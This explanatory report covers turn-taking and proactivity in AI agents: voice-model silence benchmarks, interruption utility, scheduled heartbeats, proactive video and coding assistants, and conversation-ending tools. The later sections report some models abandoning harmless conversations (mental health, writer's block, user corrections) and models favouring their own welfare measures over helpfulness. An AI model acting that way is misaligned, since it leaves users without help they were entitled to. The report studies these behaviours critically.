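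The formula penalises five seconds of silence much more heavily after a question that needs an immediate answer than after a rhetorical one. Five seconds after the first kind of question, *P* is about 0.95, so the squared error is 0.90 for a system that has said nothing and less than 0.01 for one that has replied. Five seconds after a rhetorical question, *P* is about 0.15, so the error is 0.02 for a silent system and 0.72 for one that has replied.

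OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 did best of the eleven systems Shamsaie and Modarressi tested, scoring 0.47 overall compared with 0.86 for people. A policy of never responding scored only 0.18 overall, but at pauses alone it scored 0.42, higher than seven of the eleven systems.

The systems did best when the speaker wanted an immediate answer and much worse otherwise. People left 74% of rhetorical turns unanswered, compared with 24% for the best closed model and less than 4% for the open ones. The systems also hardly adapted to individual speakers. When the researchers swapped the descriptions of two speakers with opposite habits, the systems' timing barely changed.

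TACT's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with human judgements, compared with 0.46 for yes-or-no scoring. Adding the speaker's intent to the yes-or-no method raised its correlation to 0.62, so intent accounts for part of the improvement and finer timing for the rest.

One reason for caution is that the people who labelled each speaker's intent could see how the listener had responded, which an agent can't. A listener's silence may have made a remark seem more rhetorical. From the conversation's history alone, the intent was ambiguous in 38% of cases. TACT's figures for Moshi are also hard to reconcile with the other studies. Shamsaie and Modarressi report that Moshi responded within a second in at least 95% of cases, while Jiang and colleagues found that it missed most turn ends even with three seconds to respond. The TACT paper and *People Making Conversation* aren't fully independent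 evidence, because Modarressi co-wrote both and both come from the company People Make Things.

### Being able to stay silent and knowing when to

A full-duplex design lets a model stay silent, but the model still has to learn when to do so. PersonaPlex usually spoke during a pause of a second and a half, though it could have stayed silent. Moshi stayed silent more often, but it also did so when a reply was due and after its cache had lost the entry it depended on. Neither model reliably spoke up about a danger. A high rate of silence could come from good judgement, slow software or a fault, so it is hard to interpret unless the same test also measures what the model does when it should speak.

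Some newer models do better on both counts. The model that Chen and colleagues adapted from Qwen3-Omni took the turn at 17% of synthetic pauses and 27% of recorded ones on Full-Duplex-Bench, the lowest rates among the open models they compared. It wasn't simply staying silent, since it took the turn in 99.7% of cases when the user had finished. *Multimodal Duplex Interaction Agent* (2026) describes Gander, which took the floor at a suitable moment in all 100 customer-service scenarios and started too early in 8% of turns, compared with 13.5% for GPT-Realtime. Gemini Live 3.1 started too early in 19.2% of turns and answered in only 78% of scenarios.

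These results concern pauses and turn ends, which are easier to label than remarks that need correcting. They don't show that the newer models would interrupt for a good reason.

None of the three autumn experiments included GPT-Live. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* reports that GPT-Live-1 scores 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench, with large gains in the speed of turn-taking. The score combines pause handling with other behaviour, including turn-taking, so faster replies could account for much of the improvement, though GPT-Live-1 may well be better at leaving people time to think.

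## Agents that speak without being asked

A full-duplex model chooses between speech and silence in every frame, whether or not anyone has just spoken to it. This choice lets it leave a remark unanswered and also speak without being asked. A text agent can usually choose only when a message arrives. If the software also ran the model at other times, the model would still be choosing whether to speak now, so the freedom to decline a turn and the freedom to start one are the same.

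Situations differ in how likely the user is to want to hear from the agent, and in how much they lose if the agent gets this wrong. The user almost certainly wants a reply after asking a direct question. They probably don't want one after saying "Hold on, let me think" or after an hour without messages, but the agent may still have information worth sharing.

### When a remark is worth the interruption

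*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes an early use of the standard rule for deciding whether to act without being asked. LookOut, a Microsoft Research program, read the email the user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, it opened the calendar, asked whether to open it, or did nothing. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the software can take the next step.

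Let *p* be the probability that the user wants help, given what the agent has observed. There are four possible outcomes, because the agent can speak or stay silent and the user can want help or not. Horvitz gives each a utility, *u*, between 0 and 1. The expected utilities are:

speaking: *p* · *u*(speak, wanted) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(speak, unwanted)

silence: *p* · *u*(silent, wanted) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(silent, unwanted)

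Now let *B* be the benefit of speaking to someone who wants help, *u*(speak, wanted) − *u*(silent, wanted). Let *C* be the cost of speaking to someone who doesn't, *u*(silent, unwanted) − *u*(speak, unwanted). The agent should speak when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. Setting the two sides equal gives the threshold probability:

*p*\* = *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose Ana is writing to Ben about their drive. The agent could tell her that a storm may have washed out the coast road, or that her second sentence is clumsy. The utilities below are invented.

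| | Washed-out road | Clumsy sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent speaks, Ana wants the remark | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Agent is silent, Ana wants the remark | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Agent speaks, Ana doesn't want it | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Agent is silent, Ana doesn't want it | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Benefit *B* | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Cost *C* | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Threshold *p*\* | 5.3% | 71.4% |

An unwanted interruption would bother Ana equally in both cases, but the agent should mention the road if there is even a 6% chance that she needs to know about it, and comment on the sentence only if it is fairly sure she wants advice. By this standard, PersonaPlex and Moshi made a much worse mistake when they stayed silent after a speaker described a danger than when they stayed silent after an ordinary remark.

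The threshold also depends on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. If that doubled *C* to 0.10, the thresholds would rise to 10% for the road and 83% for the sentence. When a user is in a hurry, missing help they want may harm them more, which raises *B* and lowers the threshold.

An agent that applies the rule to one remark at a time misses a drawback of a low threshold. If it warns Ana whenever the chance of danger is 6%, 94 of every 100 warnings will be false alarms, and she may stop listening. If she heeded only one warning in ten, *B* would fall to 0.09 and the threshold would rise to 36%. An agent that warns people often therefore has to include in the cost of each warning the chance that they will ignore later ones.

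The agent can also ask first. Suppose opening the calendar is worth 1.0 to a user who wants it and 0.4 to one who doesn't, asking is worth 0.9 and 0.8, and doing nothing is worth 0.5 and 1.0. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the calendar opened, the best policy is to do nothing when *p* is below 33%, ask when it is between 33% and 80%, and open the calendar when it is above 80%. This works well for LookOut because a wrongly opened calendar is more of a nuisance than a question. It helps a conversational agent less, since "Can I mention something?" takes almost as much attention as a short remark. A silent signal takes less attention. In one mode, LookOut put a red check mark on its icon when it would otherwise have acted, much as the meeting agent that Oh and colleagues tested raised its hand.

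An agent can also wait before speaking. Horvitz timed how long people read a message before they opened the calendar, and found that the delay grew nonlinearly with the message's length. LookOut used this finding to decide how long to delay its offers. If it asked a question and the user said "hmmm" or "uh", it waited longer for an answer. If none came, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

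LookOut offered only one kind of help, and Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 emails sorted by whether they called for calendar help. A general agent could say almost anything, and each possible remark has its own *p*, *B* and *C*. It can't learn all of these from 1,000 examples, so the systems below replace the calculation with rougher methods.

### Waking up with nothing to say

A text model does nothing between calls, so the simplest way to let it speak first is to call it on a schedule. OpenClaw does this with a "heartbeat", which runs the agent every 30 minutes by default. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, as of October 2026, the scheduler sends the model a fixed prompt as if it were a user message. The prompt tells the model to follow a short checklist, if it has one, and to reply NO_REPLY if nothing needs attention. The model is still only answering a message, but the option to decline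 lets it start a conversation with its owner only when something needs attention.

In July 2026, OpenClaw still used its older code word, HEARTBEAT_OK. The October version also accepts it, and discards any reply that starts or ends with it if the rest of the reply is 300 characters or less. A warning such as "The coast road is closed. HEARTBEAT_OK" would therefore not be delivered. OpenClaw instructs agents to leave the code word out of alerts.

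The agent can also call a tool and set its "notify" field to true or false. If the field is false, the user sees nothing, but the software keeps any meaningful result as context for the user's next message. An agent that notices something at three in the morning can then mention it when the user writes at breakfast, which is often better than speaking at once or forgetting it.

With a heartbeat every 30 minutes, an agent decides whether to speak 48 times a day. If it spoke needlessly just 5% of those times, it would send two or three unwanted messages daily. OpenClaw's defaults discourage such messages. The standard prompt includes an instruction not to infer tasks from old conversations, and an owner who wants an occasional "anything you need?" has to schedule it. Heartbeats wait while the agent is busy, and owners can limit them to certain hours. By default, alerts go to the owner's private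 messages and never to a group.

An agent uses computing power even when it stays silent. OpenClaw estimates that a heartbeat with the full conversation history takes about 100,000 tokens, or 4.8 million a day at the default interval, most of them spent deciding that there is nothing to say. Leaving out the history cuts each heartbeat to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, but the agent then has less information about what the user has been doing, and so about whether they would welcome a message.

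A fixed schedule also works poorly for urgent news. If something happens just after a heartbeat, the message about it has to wait nearly half an hour, which is acceptable for a calendar clash but too slow for a kitchen fire. OpenClaw can wake an agent for particular events too, such as the end of a long-running command. Its documentation gives no figures on how often people find the resulting messages useful.

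### Scoring a private thought

In *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) give an agent a supply of possible remarks and have it rate its motivation to make each one. They first tested whether models could predict the next speaker in recorded group chats. When the last speaker had addressed someone, GPT-4o named the next speaker correctly 70% of the time. When anyone could speak next, it was correct 12% of the time, about the same as guessing. Liu and colleagues concluded that the record of a conversation is little help in predicting who will choose to speak, because that depends on what people are thinking.

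In groups of three, 24 participants held short text chats on Slack, then reviewed them message by message, explaining what they had thought of saying and why they had or hadn't said it. They mentioned relevance most often (77 times). They also spoke to fill a gap in what the group knew (33) and held back to give others a chance to speak (33). Urgency came up only 14 times, perhaps because little in a chat about holidays is urgent.

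The agent built on these findings works in five steps:

1. A new message arrives, or ten seconds pass without one.
2. The agent retrieves memories related to the latest message.
3. A language model writes a few thoughts of under 15 words each, such as "I wonder how long Bob's hike was".
4. The model gives reasons for and against saying each thought, then rates the agent's motivation to say it from 1 to 5.
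5. The agent says its highest-rated thought if the rating passes a threshold. There is a separate threshold for cutting in when the last speaker has addressed someone else.

If no thought passes the threshold when anyone may speak, the agent may still make a quick remark, with a probability that the designer sets. When someone addresses the agent directly, it always says its best thought, even if it falls below the threshold.

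The rating is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Probabilities of 20% for 3, 60% for 4 and 20% for 5 give a rating of 4.0. The software then multiplies this by 1.02 for each time step since the agent last spoke. With a threshold of 4.09, the agent would hold this thought back after one step, when it scores 4.08, and say it after two, when it scores 4.16, even though the thought is no better and nobody wants to hear it more.

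This score therefore measures the agent's reasons to talk, unlike Horvitz's *p*. It reflects other people's interests only through criteria such as balance and relevance, and it does not account for how disruptive an interruption would be. Liu and colleagues had to set the thresholds by trial and error. Choosing the highest-rated of several thoughts also favours thoughts that the model has overrated. Having the model argue against each thought partly corrects this, and they found that it reduced inflated scores.

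The main test used 100 simulated conversations among four AI characters. Half used Inner Thoughts, and the rest used a model that predicted the next speaker and wrote a reply from that character's fixed profile. Ten people watched pairs of conversations and preferred the Inner Thoughts version 82% of the time. This result clearly favors the system, but not necessarily its timing, because the two versions also differed in what the characters said. Liu and colleagues had also already shown that the predictor used for comparison did poorly when anyone could speak next.

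In a smaller study, 12 people chatted in pairs on Slack with three versions of the agent. One talked constantly, one joined in whenever it had something relevant to say, and one spoke unprompted only when its motivation was high. Six people liked the middle version best, four preferred the constant talker, and two preferred the quiet one, which seven people ranked last. Participants described the quiet version as passive and uninterested.

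This doesn't necessarily contradict the RESPOND study, in which half of the six participants turned the agent's assertiveness down to about 0.2, because both studies are tiny and their settings aren't comparable. The Slack conversations were ten-minute chats about hobbies, travel and weekends, with people who had come to talk to a chatbot. An extra remark does almost no harm in that setting, and a silent partner makes the exercise rather pointless. Someone trying to finish a report would probably rank the three agents differently.

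### Video models that speak or wait

A model that watches video often has to speak when nobody has said anything. *JoyAI VL Interaction Report* argues that the moment for a warning or a cheer comes "before anyone thinks to ask" and quickly passes. Thinking Machines gives the example of an ordinary voice assistant asked to count push-ups. The assistant says "Sure thing!" but never counts any, because it speaks only in response to sound.

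*ProactiveVideoQA* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is a test for such models built from 1,377 videos. The model gets a question at the start, such as which suspicious activities are happening, and has to answer when the relevant scene appears. To test ordinary models, the researchers showed them a few seconds of video at a time. After each segment, the model had to indicate that it had no answer, indicate that its answer was unchanged, or give a new one.

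Each right answer has a time window. Within it, GPT-4.1 scores everything the model has said so far as 0 for wrong, 1 for partly right or 2 for mostly right. Before the model says anything, its score is 0.5, on the grounds that no answer is better than a wrong one. The final result is the average score over the window as a percentage of the maximum, so a model that never speaks gets 25%.

The recommended version of the measure also halves each delay, so that lateness doesn't outweigh correctness. Suppose the window lasts ten seconds and the model replies after four, which counts as two. If the reply is right, the model gets 0.5 points per second for two seconds and 2 points per second for eight, a total of 17 out of a possible 20, or a score of 85. If the reply is wrong and the model never corrects it, the score is 5.

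These points work like Horvitz's utilities. An immediate answer scores 100 points if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, while silence scores 25, so answering has the higher expected score when the chance of being right is above 25%. The benchmark uses the same threshold for shoplifting as for diced carrots.

| System | Web videos | First-person videos | TV series | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
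| Constant silence | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| VideoLLM-Online | 25.9 | 25.0 | 18.3 | 25.0 |
| MMDuet | 38.9 | 46.0 | 21.1 | 27.4 |
| InternVL-2.5 8B | 48.2 | 57.8 | 41.5 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 47.8 | 65.8 | 59.4 | 47.7 |
| People | 38.6 | 38.2 | 47.0 | 53.6 |

VideoLLM-Online and MMDuet were both designed to decide for themselves when to speak. VideoLLM-Online scored 25.0 on surveillance, but the first row shows that it would have scored the same by staying silent, so this is not evidence of even a weak ability to spot crimes. On TV series, it would have scored higher by staying silent. People scored modestly because they had to pause the video and type, and often answered late.

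On surveillance videos, 99% of MMDuet's follow-up replies duplicated what it had already said. Its score rose from 27.4 to 42.5 when the researchers removed its earlier replies from its context, another case of a model doing better without its own output in context.

The baseline identifies models that gain nothing by speaking, but the measure still misses much of the harm they can do because it scores only what a model says inside the windows. In the surveillance videos, which average two minutes, the windows cover about 19 seconds, so a model could raise false alarms for the other 102 seconds without lowering its score. A separate count of false interventions would fix this.

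Thinking Machines ran a version of the test on real-time voice models. It asked the question aloud, told the model to stay quiet until the answer appeared, and then played the video without sound. The company reports that existing models either stayed silent or gave wrong answers, and that none could meaningfully do the task. *Turn-Based AI Harnesses Limit Collaboration*, a summary of the company's announcement, gives TML-Interaction-Small's score as 33.5. Staying silent scores 25, so the model covered about 11% of the distance from silence to a perfect score.

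GPT-4.1-mini did far better in the original study, where software prompted it every few seconds to say whether it had an answer. The two set-ups are too different to compare the scores directly, but the gap suggests that real-time systems may fail more because nothing prompts their models when it is time to speak than because the models can't recognise when to speak.

The company's other tests had similar results. In one, a user asks the model to remind them to breathe in and out every four seconds. In another, the user asks it to supply the right word whenever they slip into a different language. According to the summary, TML-Interaction-Small scored 64.7% and 81.7% on these tests, while a GPT model scored 4.3% and 2.9%. In all of these tests, however, the user has said in advance what they want to hear, so the model has to find the right moment but doesn't have to judge whether a remark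 is welcome, which is the harder part of speaking unasked.

Models can also learn to stay silent too often. *MMDuet2* (Wang et al., 2026) describes a successor to MMDuet trained on 52,000 videos. According to Machine Heart's *Proactive Interaction for Video Multimodal Models*, the model was too quiet at first because its training examples contained so many instances of "NO REPLY". At that stage it scored 27.6 on TV series, barely more than a model that never replies would, according to Wizwand's leaderboard *Proactive Video Question Answering on ProactiveVideoQA TV*. Reinforcement learning that rewarded timely and correct answers raised the score to 43.4. Nama and colleagues had the same problem with group chats and found a similar solution.

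### Unrequested help for programmers

Programming assistants are a good place to measure interruption because programmers concentrate hard and the software can monitor what they are doing. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) compared an assistant that spoke only when asked with two that could offer help unprompted. With the proactive versions, people felt more productive but more disrupted. They needed significantly less time to make sense of each of the assistant's actions, but the time they took to express what they wanted didn't change significantly.

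The finding on time comes from 857 episodes in which the programmer and the assistant both took part. Offers that the programmer ignored don't count as episodes, though the harm from an interruption is most likely to appear there. If a programmer looks up, dismisses a suggestion and spends a minute finding their place again, the average doesn't include that minute.

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) followed developers for five days of their own work. Of the developers, 66% said the unprompted suggestions helped them finish tasks more quickly, and 60% said the suggestions helped them finish more easily. They again understood unprompted suggestions faster than help they had asked for. But they mostly asked for help when they wanted information, while unprompted suggestions more often contained usable code, so the difference may depend more on the kind of help than on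 who started the exchange.

The same study shows that a good suggestion can be badly timed. After a developer rejected one of its edits, the assistant sometimes made another offer, which developers generally rejected too. A rejection is strong evidence that *p* is low, but it isn't conclusive for everyone, since a few participants liked it when the assistant opened a chat with the relevant context already loaded.

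*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) makes larger claims about timing, but second-hand, from two studies it cites. In a two-week study of a wellbeing assistant, 18 users accepted the same suggestions three times as often at moments they considered appropriate. This is partly circular, because people who want a suggestion are likely to consider the moment appropriate. In a study of 24 developers, help timed to natural pauses raised efficiency by 17%, but frequent suggestions led some to wait for the AI instead of trying a problem themselves. This reliance is easy to overlook because developers who are waiting for help will welcome it.

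These studies suggest that unprompted help can be worthwhile for programmers, especially between tasks. Nobody can yet estimate *C*, because the studies recorded how people felt about interruptions or what they did with the suggestions they accepted, not how much the unwanted ones set back their work.

### When the company counts replies

Chatbots that message people first also involve a choice between speaking and staying silent, but the company sets the threshold for speaking, and its interests may differ from the user's. In July 2025, Meta confirmed that it was testing follow-up messages from the custom chatbots in its apps. A bot could send a follow-up only within 14 days of a conversation, and only if the user had sent it at least five messages. If the user ignored the follow-up, the bot would not send another. Meta said the aim was to let people keep exploring topics that interested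 them.

These limits are sensible, but they are crude estimates of *p*. Five messages from someone last week are weak evidence that they want to talk now. The rule about ignored messages is better because it uses the person's reaction to being interrupted.

OpenAI took a different approach in September 2025 with Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that researches topics in advance and presents the results once a day. A daily batch keeps *C* low because people can read it when they like. It's too slow for urgent information, but most of what an assistant might volunteer can wait.

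The easiest way for a company to judge such features is to count engagement, such as replies, visits or time spent. Suppose it scores each message 1 if the user replies and 0 if they don't, and scores silence 0. A message can never do worse than silence, so the measured *C* is zero, and so is the threshold *p*\*. Under this scoring, the company should send every message that has any chance of a reply.

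The engagement measure can miss harm to users. Suppose an agent sends three welcome messages and seven unwelcome ones, valued like the remarks about Ana's clumsy sentence. The welcome messages bring a total benefit of 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 and the unwelcome ones a total harm of 7 × 0.05 = 0.35, so users are worse off overall. If the three welcome messages get replies, the engagement measure still records three successes and no failures.

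When success is measured by engagement, a harmful message can count as a good one. De Freitas and colleagues found that when companion apps put emotional pressure on users who said goodbye, people often kept writing out of curiosity or anger. An app that started a conversation with "I guess you've forgotten me" might get many replies for the same reasons, and each would raise its measured engagement.

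Some of the harm from interruptions eventually reaches the company, when people mute or delete the app. But this happens long after most of the interruptions, and someone who is merely annoyed may never do either. Each company also sees only its own messages. If ten apps each send one a day, the user is interrupted ten times a day, and none of the companies has an obvious reason to hold back.

A fairer test would withhold the messages from a random group of users and later ask both groups how well they had done at what they use the product for. The company could also ask users about a sample of messages, including ones they had ignored. Horvitz's program, LookOut, offered a more direct solution by letting users decide how much an interruption mattered. They could enter their own utilities or simply set the two probability thresholds at which it would ask or act.

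## Agents that can end a conversation

Ending a conversation is the strongest form of not replying, because neither the agent nor the user can take another turn in that chat. The agent or the application also tells the user that the chat has ended, whereas a declined turn changes nothing on the screen.

A model's announcement that it is leaving doesn't end a conversation unless software enforces it. Ash, for example, kept replying after it had announced that it was done. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in tests of eight models that had no way to end a conversation. In each test, a user asked for help with a harmless task, then became more abusive over five messages. By the fifth message, Gemini 3.1 Pro had stated unconditionally in 24 of 48 conversations that it would not continue, and GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 15.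 Four other models, including Claude Fable 5, never did. In four conversations, DeepSeek V4 Pro or Qwen3 Max made the statement after the fourth message. The researchers sent the fifth anyway, and the model repeated that it was leaving in only one of the four.

An agent can also stay available without doing much visible work on the task. Claude Fable 5 offered further help in all 48 of its final replies but did visible work in only 7, while Grok 4.5 did some in 44.

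Some products have been able to end conversations since 2023. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) describes Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could close a conversation when a classifier fired or when the user became confrontational. Users complained that it did this too often. Auren, a personal-growth app built on Claude, lets the model block a user for as long as it chooses, including permanently.

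### Anthropic's exit

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (15 August 2025) announced that those two models could end conversations in the company's consumer chat apps. Claude may do so when the user asks, or as a last resort when a user persists with harmful requests or abuse, several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, and there is no hope of a productive exchange. Anthropic tells Claude not to end a conversation when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

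In the Anthropic demonstration, a user asks Claude to end the chat. Claude warns that this is permanent and asks the user to confirm. According to the tool instructions that Ensign and colleagues cite, Claude must also warn an abusive user before ending the chat, but doesn't need the user's agreement.

After the model ends a conversation, the user can't send new messages in it. They can start another immediately, and their other chats are unaffected. They can also edit and retry an earlier message, which creates a new branch of the ended conversation. Someone whose angry messages ended a conversation about a months-long project can therefore resume from a point before them. But an abusive user can also use a new branch to continue the abuse, so ending the conversation gives the model only weak protection.

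Anthropic built the exit mainly in case Claude has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for their own sake. The company called itself "highly uncertain" about this and presented the exit as a precaution with little downside. In tests before release, Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and a pattern of "apparent distress" with real users who sought harmful content. It also tended to end such conversations in simulations when it had the option.

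The argument has the same form as Horvitz's rule for interruptions. Even a small probability that the exit helps the model can justify it if the downside for users is very small, and the strict conditions keep it small.

### What has changed since

*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, says that "some Claude models" can end conversations with abusive users on claude.ai. It presents this ability as a step taken partly for Claude's wellbeing, though it calls Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain".

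Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had no tool for ending a conversation when Anthropic assessed a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 5*, a third-party summary of that assessment, lists the lack of this tool among the model's most consistent concerns in three long interviews. According to a passage quoted in *AI Can Hang Up Now, It Still Takes the Abuse* (Mehta, 2026), however, the model said that in most cases it would rather try to help abusive users than leave.

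Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reports that the model similarly wanted to be able to end abusive conversations. In interviews, the model described this ability as a minimal form of control, not as relief from distress, which had been central to the case for it in 2025.

The same assessment found that, over several generations, Claude models had become more likely to choose measures for their own welfare, such as an end-conversation tool, over being more helpful to users. Mythos 5 reversed this trend and was more willing than recent models to choose helpfulness. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more content with its circumstances, or may give more weight to people's circumstances, but doesn't claim to know. The blogger thezvi would like models to move in the other direction, and notes in *Fable and Mythos* that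 the model can already end abusive chats.

### How often models leave

Ensign and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship program, gave models three ways to leave, or "bail". Models could call a tool or write the code word SWITCHCONVERSATION. In the third version, the researchers asked after each reply whether the model wanted to continue. None of these methods ended the conversation, and the researchers told the models so in the instructions. They offered a switch to a new interaction with the context cleared, because they thought that "end the conversation" might deter models from leaving.

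Ensign and colleagues then had three open models continue real chats that people had held with other models. The models bailed out of between 0.28% and 32% of conversations, depending on the model and the form of exit. The researchers think the true range is closer to 0.06% to 7%. Models bailed more often after another model's replies than after their own, which could have inflated the rates up to fourfold. The researchers also checked 8,319 cases in which one model had chosen to leave in answer to the question, and found that 22% were mistakes. For instance, if a user had been asking for translations, the model might treat the question as the next text to translate.

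To compare more models, the researchers wrote BailBench, a set of 1,630 single messages. The median bail rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open models. These rates aren't estimates of how often models would leave a conversation in ordinary use, since about 90% of the messages were harmful requests and none came from a user who had become abusive over time.

Rewording the option to leave mostly changed how often models left, while changing its form also changed which conversations they left, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. The order of the options also affected how often models left. On 59 harmless prompts, the small model Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B left 59% of the time when the question listed leaving first and 11% when it listed continuing first. That model was an outlier, but others also favored one position.

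Ensign and colleagues reply that people's preferences also depend on wording, so this sensitivity doesn't make a model's preferences unimportant. That seems right, but it doesn't help a developer choose which exit to give a model. If the tool and the question lead a model to leave different conversations, the developer can't tell which ones it would prefer to leave, or whether it has a stable preference.

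### Leaving and refusing

A model can refuse a request without ending the conversation, and it can also choose to leave even when it complies. Ensign and colleagues found that up to 13% of the real conversations led to a bail without a refusal. On two Qwen models, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) tended to reduce refusals but raised the rate of bailing without refusing from at most 2% to as much as 34%. Across models, the refusal rate did not clearly predict the bail rate.

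Some of these figures may exaggerate the difference. With the tool and the code word, the researchers couldn't observe whether a model would have refused in the same reply, so they multiplied its chance of not refusing a prompt by its chance of bailing on it. If a model refuses half the time and bails half the time, this method estimates that it bails without refusing 25% of the time, even if it bails only when it would have refused.

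A model may also use an exit tool just to refuse a request. When given a tool that only produced a random word, Qwen2.5-7B called it instead of answering awkward requests. A call to an exit tool is therefore not enough to show a preference for leaving the conversation.

### A smaller follow-up

Mehta gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an exit tool, with rules paraphrased from Anthropic's, and ran 96 scripted conversations in which the user never backed off.

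| What the user did | Conversations the model ended |
|---|---|
| Asked it to end the chat | 12 of 12 |
| Kept requesting harmful material | 8 of 16 |
| Sent "what" or "ping" endlessly | 2 of 8 |
| Was rude but wanted the task done | 2 of 12 |
| Insulted it repeatedly | 0 of 16 |
| Insisted that it existed to serve them | 0 of 12 |
| Pleaded with it not to leave them | 0 of 12 |
| Expressed serious distress | 0 of 8 |

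The rules listed persistent abuse as a reason to leave, but the model never left because of insults. In one conversation, a user asked for a haiku and kept insulting the model, which wrote more haiku and replied to the last insult with "I'm here. What do you need?" This fits what Mythos Preview said about preferring to help. However, Mehta's insults were fairly mild, and Sonnet 4.6 is a different model.

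Having the option to leave didn't make the model firmer while it stayed. Its replies to insults were about half a point more appeasing on a five-point scale than in conversations without the tool. However, Sonnet 4.6 also scored the replies, and the change across all categories was small enough to be due to chance.

An exit tool also does little against a harmful request that the model doesn't recognize as harmful. In one conversation, a user who claimed to be a medical student asked for lethal doses of common painkillers. The model gave this information several times and never used the tool.

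### Users in danger

The model stayed in all eight of Mehta's conversations with distressed users, as the exception for people at risk requires. This is encouraging, but a model that abandoned one in five such users would still have a 17% chance of staying in all eight conversations. The users also expressed their distress openly, and the model had instructions to stay.

The exception is harder to apply when a vulnerable person doesn't look vulnerable. Someone in crisis may be abusive or keep asking for something dangerous, which are the behaviors that permit Claude to end the conversation. The exception protects them only if Claude notices the risk. They could open a new chat, but they may not after being cut off.

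Without careful rules, models may leave much milder conversations. Ensign and colleagues saw Qwen leave conversations about mental-health concerns and even writer's block, saying the subject was too emotional. It also left after users correctly pointed out its mistakes. The researchers warn that leaving a conversation about normal bodily functions could make a user feel ashamed. Describing the exit as a last resort reduces these errors, but they worry that it may also prevent some justified exits.

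Staying can protect people as well. When a user asked for help covering up a bomb they had planted in a crowded building, models refused but did not leave. Ensign and colleagues suggest this is because a model that stays may be able to talk the user out of it.

### Does the exit protect anyone?

Supporters argue that without a way to end the conversation, a model has to keep answering an abusive user even when its output includes a request to leave. If there is even a modest chance that this matters to the model, they argue, letting it leave a few extreme conversations seems a small concession.

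Critics object that developers trained the model to produce these outputs. A model trained to avoid harmful requests may leave conversations that contain them because of that training, even if nothing is better or worse for the model. Anthropic answers that a preference's role in the model's current psychology matters more than its origin. It considers values meaningful if they guide behavior robustly and survive reflection, but admits that it doesn't yet measure this thoroughly. By that standard, the bail results are poor evidence of meaningful values, since the choice to leave depended heavily on the form of the exit.

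The models' own statements can't settle the matter. In 99% of its interview answers on these subjects, Mythos 5 said it had no way to verify whether its introspection reached its underlying computations. It may also have learned that caveat in training. thezvi, who takes model welfare seriously, warns that researchers can easily fool themselves, because what a model says about itself depends on the circumstances of the question.

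Goldstein and Lederman (2025), in *Claude’s Right to Die?*, accept that Claude might have welfare but argue that the ability to end a conversation could harm it. They distinguish the model from its instances, each of which exists for one conversation. Because two instances share no information and can behave very differently, they argue that if anything has beliefs and desires, it is the instance. Ending the conversation for good would then end the instance's life, though Anthropic has offered this as a harmless way out of an unpleasant chat. Branching from an earlier point in the conversation may not save the instance either, since most people would not regard being returned to their 2015 selves as survival.

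This argument is a better reason to tell the model what leaving might mean than to remove the exit. An instance also stops when a user never writes again, as Goldstein and Lederman acknowledge, so an exit may not shorten its existence by much. They also concede that the end of a chat could be more like dreamless sleep than death if companies save old chats and someone later resumes them.

Letting a model end a narrow range of conversations seems a reasonable precaution because it does little harm to users, even though the evidence that models have welfare is weak. The same evidence would not justify letting models leave whenever a conversation seemed unpleasant, because many more people would then lose help they needed. People who think language models have no welfare will regard any harm to users as unjustified.

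### When the user only needs a moment

Anthropic expects the vast majority of users never to notice that Claude can end a conversation. The feature therefore doesn't help a user planning a trip who writes "Hold on, let me think", or one who wants their "thanks, you too" to be the last word. Claude could end the chat if either asked, but the trip planner would then have to edit an earlier message or open a new chat to continue.

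Ensign and colleagues briefly suggest making the model's replies optional without ending the conversation. They intend this for users who are upset, so that the model could start responding again once the user calmed down or changed the subject. This option would also suit the planner and avoid Goldstein and Lederman's objection, since the conversation would remain open.

Skipping a turn would not entirely replace ending the conversation. A user whose insults get no response can't tell whether the agent is ignoring them or has crashed, whereas an exit comes with an announcement. An agent that skips a turn also has to process the message, unless a separate gate stops the message first. If reading abuse is part of what might harm a model, silence alone won't prevent that harm. A temporary block like Auren's would prevent it and still let the user come back later.

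## How people treat agents that always answer and agents that stay silent

People have to be careful what they say aloud around an agent that answers everything. If an agent sometimes stays silent, they have to work out why. Researchers have filmed people coping with constant replies, but the evidence on silence comes mainly from agents that pause before replying and from experiments in which people ignore another person.

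### Saying goodbye three times

*Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025) analyzes video of French speakers talking with two voice agents. The recordings from 2022 show 100 encounters between museum visitors and Pepper, a humanoid robot with scripted replies. Another 11 conversations, recorded in 2025, show people using ChatGPT's voice mode on their phones while doing something else, such as playing cards. ChatGPT's replies were far more capable than Pepper's, but both agents apparently treated silence as the end of a speaker's turn, so they answered any speech they detected.

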